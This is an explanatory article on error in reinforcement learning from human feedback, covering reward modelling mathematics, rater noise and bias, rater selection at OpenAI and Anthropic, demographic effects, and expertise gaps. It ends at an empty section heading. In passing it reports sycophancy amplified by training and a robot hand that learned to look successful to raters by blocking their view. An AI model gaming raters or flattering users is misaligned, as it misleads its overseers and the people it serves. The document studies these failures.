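# Rater selection and reward design as sources of error in reinforcement learning from human feedback

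## How do human ratings become a training signal, and where can error enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people rate highly. After its first training on web text, a model only continues the text it is given. RLHF is one of the steps that turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The method has its roots in revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that people's choices reveal their goals, and a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised today's form. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. People judge the model's responses, a second model learns to imitate those judgments, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the second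 model scores highly. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat had all been trained with some version of RLHF.

Developers use human ratings because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can, however, tell a better answer from a worse one, usually with less effort than it would take to write the better one. The ratings therefore stand in for the formula, and they are the language model's only source of information about what it would have contained.

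### From a comparison to a score

For example, a language model in training, called the policy, might receive the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and write two responses. Response A is a single line: ten to twelve minutes, then into cold water. Response B gives the same time within three paragraphs on pan size, altitude and the age of the egg. A rater, a person who judges responses for training, reads both and marks the better one. This judgment is called a preference comparison.

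The dataset records only part of the rater's judgment. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The "chosen" label also means only that a response was preferred to the one beside it. If both responses give the wrong cooking time, one of them is still labeled "chosen."

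Casper and colleagues give an example of how recording only wins and losses can lose information. Suppose one type of response is always worth 1 to the rater. A second type is worth 10, but the rater notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise counts it as 0. The first type wins 60% of the comparisons, although the second averages 4 even by the rater's own count.

The next step fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score r. Comparisons contain no numbers, so the fit needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

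P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every score would change no prediction. The formula also assumes that a single set of scores underlies all raters' answers, which is wrong when raters want different things.

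Training then adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it computes a loss, and it lowers the average of that loss over the whole dataset:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose four raters compare the egg answers and three prefer A. If d is the score gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss is −¾ log sigmoid(d) − ¼ log sigmoid(−d). The loss is 0.69 with no gap and rises to 0.80 with a gap of 3, because a gap that large makes the one vote for B very improbable. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.56 when sigmoid(d) is three quarters. The fitted gap is therefore ln 3, or about 1.10, which is the logarithm of the 3-to-1 odds in the vote.

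In practice, a reward model fits one set of parameters to many thousands of comparisons, so it matches any single vote only roughly, and what it learns from one prompt affects its scores on others. This generalization makes the method practical, since nobody could rate every possible response, but it also lets raters' habits influence scores on prompts that no rater saw. For example, if raters favour short answers across many prompts, the reward model can learn to score brevity itself.

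### From a score to a trained policy

In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective has two terms:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy π's response to it, and E is the average over prompts and responses. The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started as, π_start. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy matches the starting model, and it grows as the policy favours text that the starting model would rarely produce. β sets the weight of the penalty. Casper and colleagues report that without such a penalty, language models trained this way often end up writing nonsense.

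The policy that maximises this objective has a known form, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use to trace errors through the pipeline:

π*(y|x) is proportional to π_start(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write A and B. With a score gap of ln 3 and β = 1, the best policy writes A three times as often as B, which matches the raters' vote. With β = 0.5 the odds are 9 to 1. With β = 0.1 they are 59,049 to 1, so the policy almost never writes B. The policy would amplify the majority's preference in the same way if the majority were mistaken, which is the simplest reason why optimisation enlarges errors.

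Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It expresses the difference in score between two responses in terms of the policy's own probabilities. DPO still relies on the comparisons and the Bradley–Terry assumption, so errors in the ratings also reach the policy.

Developers usually repeat this process several times, with raters judging the newest policy's responses. Casper and colleagues warn that responses scored too high become more common in each new batch, while those scored too low disappear, so raters cannot correct the low scores.

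The reward model is only one part of the reward function, which is everything that scores a response during training: one or more reward models, fixed rules, penalties such as the KL penalty, and the weights that combine them. A developer might add a second reward model for safety, a program that checks arithmetic, or a penalty for length. Suppose that, unlike in the earlier vote, three of four raters prefer B, the long egg answer, and the reward model scores it 1.10 above A. B is 150 words longer, and the developer subtracts 0.01 per word, so B loses 1.50 relative to A and finishes 0.40 behind. The raters made no mistake and the reward model matches their votes exactly, but the person who chose 0.01 overruled them, perhaps for a good reason and perhaps without noticing.

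### Random error, systematic error and a wrong target

A rating can be wrong only relative to a target, which is what the developer wants the ratings to measure. The target may be the developer's own wishes, the facts, or the public's preferences. Rating errors are either random, with no consistent direction, or systematic, skewing the ratings one way. The developer can also choose the wrong target, in which case even accurate ratings measure something the developer did not need.

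Random error is the mildest of these. If 80% of raters would choose answer A when judging with care, and each recorded choice has a 10% chance of being flipped by a slip or inattention, the recorded share for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The fitted score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still leads. In general, a flip rate of ε multiplies each preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the preferred answer stays ahead as long as ε is below one half. Collecting more ratings reduces the standard error of the 74%, from about 4.4 percentage points with 100 ratings to 0.44 with 10,000.

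Anyone who knows the flip rate can undo its effect, since (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 gives back the original 0.80. Robust DPO, a version of DPO, builds this correction into its loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which describes the method, puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20% and notes that at 50% the labels are pure noise, so no learning is possible.

That range may be too optimistic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 125,334 of the 321,600 labels (39%) in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, as noisy. If 39% of labels were flipped at random, an 80% preference would shrink to about 57%, which still favors the same response but much less strongly. However, the 39% figure is an estimate, and a flagged label may reflect a real minority preference rather than a mistake. The paper also argues that noise is concentrated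 on complex or ambiguous prompts, so an average rate understates the noise on those prompts and overstates it on easier ones.

Experiments support the arithmetic for random errors that favour no particular kind of response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models after corrupting growing shares of the labels at random, then tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Accuracy was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels corrupted, 0.757 with half and 0.722 with three quarters. It fell to 0.532, close to guessing, only when the labels were entirely random. With three quarters corrupted, accuracy was still 0.872 on ordinary chat comparisons and 0.743 on safety comparisons, but only 0.548 on the harder chat comparisons. The paper reports similar robustness to "systematic shift noise", its term for errors in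 how raters calibrate the scale. It did not test errors that favour one kind of response.

A bias of that kind can reverse which answer wins when the same amount of random error would not. Suppose 30% of raters always choose the longer answer, and 60% of the others prefer the shorter one. The shorter answer then gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the votes and loses. If 30% of the ratings had instead been flipped at random, it would have kept 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% and won. With the other raters' preference still at 60%, the shorter answer loses once more than one rater in six chooses by length alone.

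When the rater pool favors the wrong answer, collecting more ratings makes the problem worse in one respect. Suppose the shorter answer is the right one, but only 42% of the pool prefers it. With 100 votes, it still wins a majority by chance about one time in twenty-five. With 10,000 votes it practically never does, and the narrow margin of error makes the wrong result look well supported.

A bias among raters can distort the training signal even if it doesn't reverse any preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case in which strain at work makes raters more inclined to reward comforting replies. If a fifth of ratings come from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by 15 percentage points, an even split of 50% becomes 53%. The fitted score gap is then 0.12 when it should be zero. This is negligible for one pair of replies, but repeated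 across every prompt about loneliness or loss, it consistently favors comforting replies.

The same paper distinguishes this shift from correlation between raters, which is easily confused with it. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material may also answer alike. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their ratings carry only as much information as 48 independent ones. That widens the margin of error but doesn't change the 3-point shift, which would persist even if every rater judged in isolation. These values are illustrative. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, and nobody has yet directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

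The training target can be wrong even when every rating is accurate. Suppose that in the egg example the short answer confidently gives a wrong time, while the long one gives the right time with some hesitation. Raters are asked which reply they like better, and nine in ten truthfully choose the confident one. Every label correctly records what the rater liked, but the fitted reward gap is ln 9, about 2.20, in favour of the wrong time. Using more raters, or more careful and honest ones, would confirm this result. Casper and colleagues describe the general problem that reward models learn human approval, which is not the same as human benefit, and a policy can earn reward by exploiting the difference.

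Which ratings count as errors also depends on the choice of target. The 30% of raters who always choose the longer answer introduce systematic error if the developer wants to know which answer explains the matter better. But if the developer wants to know what the public likes, and 30% of the public does like length for its own sake, then 42% is the correct measurement. The votes are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two.

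### From a remark in 2023 to models of the error

In March 2023, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether a model's bias could be separated from that of the company's employees. Altman replied: "The bias I'm most nervous about is the bias of the human feedback raters." He added that selecting raters was the part OpenAI understood least well, in contrast to the first stage of training, and that the company had not yet built a way to check whether its raters were a representative sample. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, quotes the remark and divides the concern into questions that the field has long asked about its own questionnaires: whether the label is correct, whether it reflects the concept it should measure, and who does the labelling.

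Casper and colleagues' survey, published four months after the interview, mainly sorts known problems by the step at which they arise and separates those that better practice could fix from those that would remain in any version of RLHF. They count careless mistakes and unrepresentative raters as fixable. The fundamental problems include people's inability to judge very difficult work and their potential to be misled by persuasive responses. They say the boundary between the two groups is not sharp, and some of their classifications are debatable. For example, unrepresentative sampling is fixable in principle, but only after someone has decided whom the raters should represent.

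The survey also identified a fault in the standard mathematics, which models a rating as one human's judgment plus random noise. Published projects had reported agreement rates of 63% to 77%, either between raters or between raters and researchers, and researchers commonly attributed the disagreement to noise. The agreement rate alone cannot justify this, because two raters will agree 70% of the time either if they share the same view and each slips in 18% of cases, or if neither slips and the population is divided 82 to 18. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues therefore proposed a fuller model, in which each rating depends on who gives it, in what circumstances, and what that person can see. What raters can see matters in practice. In one earlier experiment, raters watched flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and the hand learned to place itself between the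 viewer and the object, where it looked successful.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) fills in parts of that model by splitting the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the rater, and momentary lapses. Adding raters averages out lapses, but it averages out individual tendencies only if they point in different directions across the rater pool (everyone whose judgments enter the dataset). It doesn't correct the error on an item that misleads everyone. Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks on which the true answer differs between raters, and they offer a test of whether a dataset looks more like that or more like one shared truth. They found evidence for every component they proposed, but in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, not in comparisons of chatbot replies.

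Other researchers have studied how rating errors affect a model's behaviour. In 2023, Casper and colleagues reported that RLHF sometimes amplified sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but that it was unclear how much RLHF contributed to the problem. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain a mechanism. They work out when a bias in raters' comparisons gives agreeable responses a higher average reward under the Bradley–Terry model, and show that this reward gap determines whether training initially makes the policy more or less sycophantic. In their computational experiments, such gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tested.

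## How are raters chosen, and whose judgment are they meant to supply?

Whether a rating counts as an error depends on what the developer wanted from the rater, and developers seldom say what that is. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles that published projects often conflate. Raters may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to examine. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the model behaves, as representatives of the public.

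### What each role asks of the rater pool

Each role calls for a different response when a rater and the developer disagree. Suppose a rater marks a joke as offensive and the developer finds it harmless. If raters extend the developer's judgment, the rater has made a mistake, and the developer can overrule the rating. If raters supply evidence, the rating is a reason for the developer to reconsider. If raters hold authority, the developer has a reason to act on the rating even while still finding the joke harmless, as the losing side in a vote accepts the result. Coyne distinguishes the last two roles by whether a rating counts because of what the rater says (evidence) or who the rater is (authority).

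A contract to rate responses does not by itself give a rater authority, and Coyne thinks no single rater has it. A group of raters can acquire it if the developer selects them at random or as a representative sample and agrees to be bound by their answers. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature and draws on philosophers who would choose political representatives by lot. One objection is that the developer still writes the instructions, pays the raters and decides how to combine their answers. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then stay out of their decisions. This shows the arrangement is possible, but a company that can rewrite its own instructions is less firmly bound than a government constrained by statute.

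The roles call for different rater pools:

| What raters supply | Whom to hire | What disagreement with the developer means | An example from Coyne |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's judgment | People who answer as the developer would | The rater is wrong | Whether the model should sound excited or neutral |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge or experience | Either side may be wrong | Whether a medication dose is correct |
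| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Nothing by itself | Whether repeating offensive words from popular songs is offensive |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | The rater's answer still counts | Whether to say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer |

The election question has a factual answer, but Coyne argues that declining to answer it is a separate decision that the public has a claim to take part in.

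Developers often hire only raters who agree with the developer's own labels. Suppose 60% of applicants share the developer's outlook and match its labels 80% of the time, while the other 40% match them 70% of the time. The developer hires everyone who matches at least 75 labels on a 100-item test. About 91% of the like-minded applicants pass, but only about 16% of the others do. The others fall from 40% of applicants to 11% of the rater pool, although their average match rate is only 10 percentage points lower.

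This test worked as intended if the raters were meant to extend the developer's judgment. If they were meant to report public opinion or represent the public, it introduced a systematic error that hiring more people who pass the test would not correct. On questions of fact, the test's effect depends on whether the developer's labels were correct.

Calls for more diverse raters should distinguish diversity from representativeness. A pool is representative if its make-up matches the population's, and diverse if it covers a wide range of relevant differences. Coyne argues that estimates of public opinion need representativeness, while judgments about harm may need diversity, because people in a particular situation are often the only ones who can foresee how a response would hurt them. A representative pool of 40 raters contains, on average, less than one member of a group that makes up 2% of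 the population, so a developer looking for harms to that group should deliberately hire more of its members. To estimate public opinion from the same raters, the developer would have to give those members' answers less weight.

Neither consideration matters if raters only extend the developer's judgment. Coyne notes that one would then expect the pool to resemble the developer's staff. Anyone who objects to that resemblance has to object to the role raters were given, not to how they were selected.

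Coyne would make that choice mainly by asking what makes an answer right. If a standard holds regardless of what anyone believes, raters should supply evidence about it. If the community's views make up the standard, as with offensiveness, raters should supply evidence about those views. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing settles the matter, the developer can impose its own judgment or let representatives decide. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product responds, and using its own judgment makes clear who is responsible for the results. But this also gives a few people a great deal of power, so Coyne favours representatives for questions with large public consequences.

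### Can one rater pool play two roles?

Some rater roles conflict with each other. A developer cannot treat raters as independent representatives of the public if it hires them for agreeing with the company, coaches them with worked examples and overrules them when they deviate. Raters also usually cannot both apply the developer's judgment and supply evidence, because they would have two standards to follow.

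Coyne allows one exception to that second conflict. The developer may prefer to get the facts right or to follow the community's standards. Raters who extend that preference should rely on the facts or the community rather than the developer's own views, and the developer should select raters who can do this.

The roles of evidence and authority are easier to combine. A jury's verdict, for example, has force partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because the court drew the jurors at random. Coyne, who takes this comparison from the philosopher David Estlund, admits that a rater told both to seek the truth and to represent a constituency might feel torn. The comparison gives developers little practical guidance, since the right selection method, instructions and voting rule depend on why they want to combine the two roles.

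Coyne describes three ways that confusion about raters' roles damages a project. *Self-defeat* occurs when one part of the process works against another, as when a developer asks raters about community standards and then dismisses those who disagree with its staff. *Fragmentation* occurs when the instructions leave the role open, so some raters guess what the company wants, others report their own views, and others imagine what most people would say. The reward model then learns from a mixture of answers to different questions. *Misattribution* occurs when a developer publicly describes the process as one thing and runs it as another. A company might claim that the public or independent experts shaped its model while it kept control of the judgments, and so appear less responsible for the outcome than it is.

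The reward model receives only the labels, so it can't distinguish a rater who answered a different question from a careless one. Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain the low agreement rates common in this field. This is plausible but remains a conjecture, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions change raters' understanding of the task.

Coyne proposes using different raters and instructions for different parts of the work, such as tone, factual accuracy and political questions. Even "helpfulness" may need to be split, because it covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Developers would then have to decide how much each part should count towards the reward. Coyne acknowledges this problem, but answers that any single reward already contains such weights and that developers should ask who has standing to set them.

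### How OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, has an unusually well documented rater pool. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They assessed applicants in four ways:

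- Applicants flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers measured agreement with their own labels.
- Applicants ranked several responses to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Applicants wrote responses to a small set of delicate prompts, and the researchers scored each from 1 to 7.
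- Applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on comparisons, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written responses. They then chose raters subjectively from the anonymised results. The question about cultural groups was a substitute for hiring by demographic group, which OpenAI could not do for legal reasons. Other developers who want a representative workforce may face the same obstacle, but academic studies can recruit participants to fill demographic quotas.

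Ouyang and colleagues write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study," because they wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They add that the preferences of the raters and of the customers whose prompts they used also shaped the model. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees, which tilted the group towards those employees' networks. The researchers do not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

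Coyne classes the project as an extension of the developer's judgment and sees a minor case of self-defeat in the question about cultural groups, which seems intended to find independent knowledge. That may be too harsh, because the researchers said they wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. The project therefore resembles the exception in which a developer prefers to follow someone else's standard. The agreement tests are harder to defend on this reading, because they would find people sensitive to other groups' concerns only if the researchers' own labels already reflected those concerns.

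OpenAI's instructions also gave raters more than one standard. The company asked them to infer what the user had intended, and it defined "helpful," "truthful" and "harmless" at length. But for borderline cases in the final evaluations, it asked which output they themselves would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. Each rater had to decide how to weigh the user's intentions, the company's definitions and their own preferences.

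OpenAI also changed the order of priorities during the project. Raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. A rater following the instructions could therefore choose one response in training and the other in the evaluation, without changing their opinion of either.

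Raters chosen to apply the developer's judgment also pass on the developer's mistakes. OpenAI instructed raters to reward honest admissions of uncertainty. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction led raters to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned to favour them too. Selecting raters who followed instructions more faithfully would have made the hedging worse.

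Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents and Americans 17%, and nearly nine in ten respondents had a university degree. Each person accounts for about five percentage points, and the contractors who did not answer may have differed. Even so, the survey is enough to show that the pool did not resemble the population of any one country or the people the model would later affect.

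Each contractor also had considerable influence. The reward model's training data covered 33,207 prompts, or about 830 per contractor if they shared the work equally. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues say they kept the team small to allow close communication. That makes sense if the aim is to teach people to judge as the researchers do, but a small team would measure public opinion poorly.

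### What the unscreened raters showed

OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These held-out raters produced no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3), compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the screened raters. The margins suggest that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. One might expect the screened raters to agree more often, since two of the four tests had selected them for agreement with the same researchers.

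The result doesn't support the idea that screening made raters more consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that the unscreened raters were better either. The agreement rates could differ for several reasons, which the rates alone can't distinguish. Two people agree more often when one response is clearly superior, so the rates are comparable only if both groups faced equally difficult comparisons. The screening may also have selected people who noticed more ways a response could be harmful, and who therefore had more to disagree about. Or the unscreened raters may have relied more on a shared shortcut, such as preferring the more detailed answer.

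The held-out group served mainly to test whether InstructGPT pleased people other than those who had trained it. They preferred its responses to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training raters did. In a related test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and used the models to predict the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for raters whose judgments were in the training data. The reward models had thus learned mostly preferences that the raters shared.

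This is good evidence that the model did not merely reflect the quirks of a few contractors, but weaker evidence about people in general. The held-out raters came from the same labour market, and GPT-3 was a weak baseline. The training raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to it 85% of the time, and almost anyone might prefer a model that follows instructions to one that often fails to. Only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts involved sensitive content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment, so even strong disagreement on those subjects would hardly affect the overall figures. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

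### Anthropic's lighter selection

In the same year, Bai and colleagues (2022) described Anthropic's early assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wanted to test a training technique, not to define helpfulness or harmlessness. In a passage that Coyne quotes, they say they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit." They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They banned a few who did very poor work, but did not filter anyone by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as worthwhile as a smaller dataset checked more intensively.

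When Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', they agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the raters were meant to extend the researchers' judgment, more than a third of their labels were wrong, and the average worker would have missed OpenAI's 75% cutoff, assuming the two companies' comparisons were equally hard. If the raters were meant to supply independent evidence about what is helpful, the disagreement doesn't show which group was right.

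Coyne classifies the project under evidence because its selection rules favor thoughtful people rather than like-minded ones. The company also ran a Slack channel where workers could discuss difficult cases with staff. Coyne considers this slightly self-defeating, though perhaps necessary, because each answer from the staff replaced some of the workers' independent judgment with the company's.

Comparing the two projects does not show which policy works better, because they differed in their models, prompts, interfaces and evaluations as well as in their raters. An experiment on rater selection would have to hold the other factors fixed, and most of the experiments that have done so varied the raters' demographic background instead of the hiring test.

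### Do different people give different ratings?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. The responses came from a model without safety training, so that raters would see some offensive material. All raters were given items from the same set of 1,761 prompts and responses, which prevents differences in subject matter from being mistaken for differences between people.

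Men were less likely than women to find a response toxic or stereotypically biased. Conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness and sensitivity than liberals and White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 found responses less helpful than the youngest group did.

The paper presents these effects as percentages, such as men rating responses "18% less toxic," but they are odds ratios, and the actual ratings differ by less. If 30% of women called a response toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 would mean that about 26% of men did. The largest effect on emotional awareness has an odds ratio of 1.44, so if 40% of White participants agreed that a response was emotionally aware, about 49% of Black participants would.

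Ali and colleagues estimated 70 demographic effects across the five scales, and only seven were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four at the usual 5% threshold, but it is unlikely to explain the four with p-values of 0.001 or below. Country had no significant effect on any scale. People within the same group also disagreed a good deal. Agreement on toxicity within each gender, political and ethnic group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Knowing a rater's group therefore helps little in predicting that person's ratings, even where group averages differ.

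An earlier study found that raters' judgments varied with their backgrounds on more ordinary tasks. For the POPQUORN dataset, Pei and Jurgens (*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, 2023) collected 45,000 judgments from 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race. The participants rated offensiveness and politeness, answered questions about texts and rewrote emails. Education, which earlier work had largely ignored, was among the background factors associated with their judgments.

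Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings in a setting closer to ordinary chatbot use. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. The sample included groups matched to the UK and US censuses by age, ethnicity and gender. Participants wrote their own prompts, some about their values or about controversial subjects. They compared up to four responses drawn from 21 models, scored each on a slider and continued the conversation with the model they had scored highest. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made a response good, which suits a study of people's own preferences.

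Participants' backgrounds affected what they asked about as well as how they judged the answers. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people. After controlling for conversation type, 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were significant at a threshold where chance would produce about 1%. So if a developer lets raters write the prompts, its choice of raters also influences which subjects the reward model is trained on.

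The ranking of the models also changed with the sample. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among African ones. Some of this movement was noise, and samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings among the top ten models. The wider sample was also limited to English speakers who did paid work online, and the researchers found that even the census-matched groups were somewhat skewed relative to recent census data.

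Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how well that choice suited the rest of the sample. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average. In the US sample, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 White people appeared to make slightly better choices for the whole population than representative groups, but those choices left non-White participants worse off.

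When researchers showed US participants the most popular model beside three others chosen at random, the participants picked it 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but most of the time they preferred one of the other models.

### Do different raters produce different models?

These differences in ratings do not prove that training on them would change a model's behaviour. Kirk and colleagues let people choose among finished models and did not train any on the ratings. Training could erase a small difference or enlarge it, so its effect on behaviour needs to be tested separately.

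Ali and colleagues used DPO to train separate versions of seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on feedback from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. Each pair of groups contributed the same number of ratings. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the results.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The paper describes these differences as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, and all three were statistically significant when pooled across the seven models. Training on one group's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness,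 and training on one group's emotional awareness ratings had no detectable effect on toxicity.

Conservatives and Black participants had given higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet training on their feedback produced models that scored lower. One possible reason is that when people already rate most responses as emotionally aware, their feedback changes the model less. Another is that GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, may judge emotional awareness more as the liberal and White participants did, so models trained on those participants' feedback would score higher because they resemble the judge. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on 50 responses, but a check by two people can't establish how the different groups would have scored the trained models. The experiment therefore shows that a group's ratings can shift a model's behaviour, but not that one group's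 ratings produce a better model.

The seven models are also not seven independent tests of the raters, since all of them learned from the same people. The sample included 138 Black participants and 208 conservatives. A different 138 Black participants might have produced a different result, and the reported p-values, which pool results across models, do not measure that uncertainty. The effects were small compared with those of some other choices in the same study. For instance, keeping every rating instead of the majority vote lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's feedback.

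*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to US opinion-poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. It found that some models trained with human feedback leaned left, and that the models poorly reflected the views of people over 65 and of widowed people. A later comparison by Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Ali and colleagues, covered 21 models and 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied far less than people's did.

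Such surveys cannot show how much of the pattern comes from the raters, because the web text, the developer's instructions and the training method could all contribute. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) presents evidence that standard training may make a model's answers less representative of the spread of views in a population. If so, even a perfectly representative rater pool could produce a model that expresses a narrow range of opinions.

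### Experts, crowdworkers and labelling companies

On factual questions, raters' knowledge matters more than how representative they are. Suppose a specialist judges correctly 90% of the time and an ordinary rater 60% of the time. If ordinary raters make their mistakes independently, the developer needs about 40 of them to match the specialist's accuracy by majority vote. If the question is so hard that ordinary raters are right only 45% of the time, adding more of them makes a wrong majority more likely. OpenAI usually had one contractor judge each comparison, which gave no protection against rater error in either case.

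Expertise does not guarantee agreement. Ouyang and colleagues report that researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4), almost exactly the rate among the InstructGPT contractors. Knowing more about the task may not settle which summary is better, because there is no single correct one, but it should settle a question about a medication dose. Developers also can't assume their own staff are the experts. Coyne points out that people who build language models have no special knowledge of medicine, which makes their labels a poor test of raters on medical questions.

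One simple precaution is to let raters decline. OpenAI generally told the InstructGPT contractors to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to make, although some used translation software to judge simple prompts in other languages. However, the most specialised prompts then receive few ratings or none, and the reward model has to extrapolate to them from easier ones.

Later reporting suggests that not every company kept this rule. *Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise* (TechCrunch, 2024) described a change in the guidelines for people who evaluated Google's Gemini models through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. These workers could previously skip prompts that required specialist knowledge, such as coding or mathematics. The new guidelines required them to rate the parts they understood and note what knowledge they lacked. They could still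 skip a prompt if information was missing or if the content was harmful and required special consent.

The Guardian (2025) interviewed GlobalLogic workers about the same kind of work in *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. One described having to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer without expertise in the subject. Accounts like this show that companies have assigned people tasks outside their competence, but they can't show how common the practice is because they come from workers who chose to speak to journalists.

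It is also unclear how much raters' lack of expertise affected the models. Google told TechCrunch that its raters also judge style and format, where a specialist may have no advantage, and that individual ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. If that is accurate, a rater who cannot follow the chemistry in an answer may distort Google's assessment of its model more than the model itself. Google could still use that assessment to decide what to train next.

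## Why do individual ratings go wrong?

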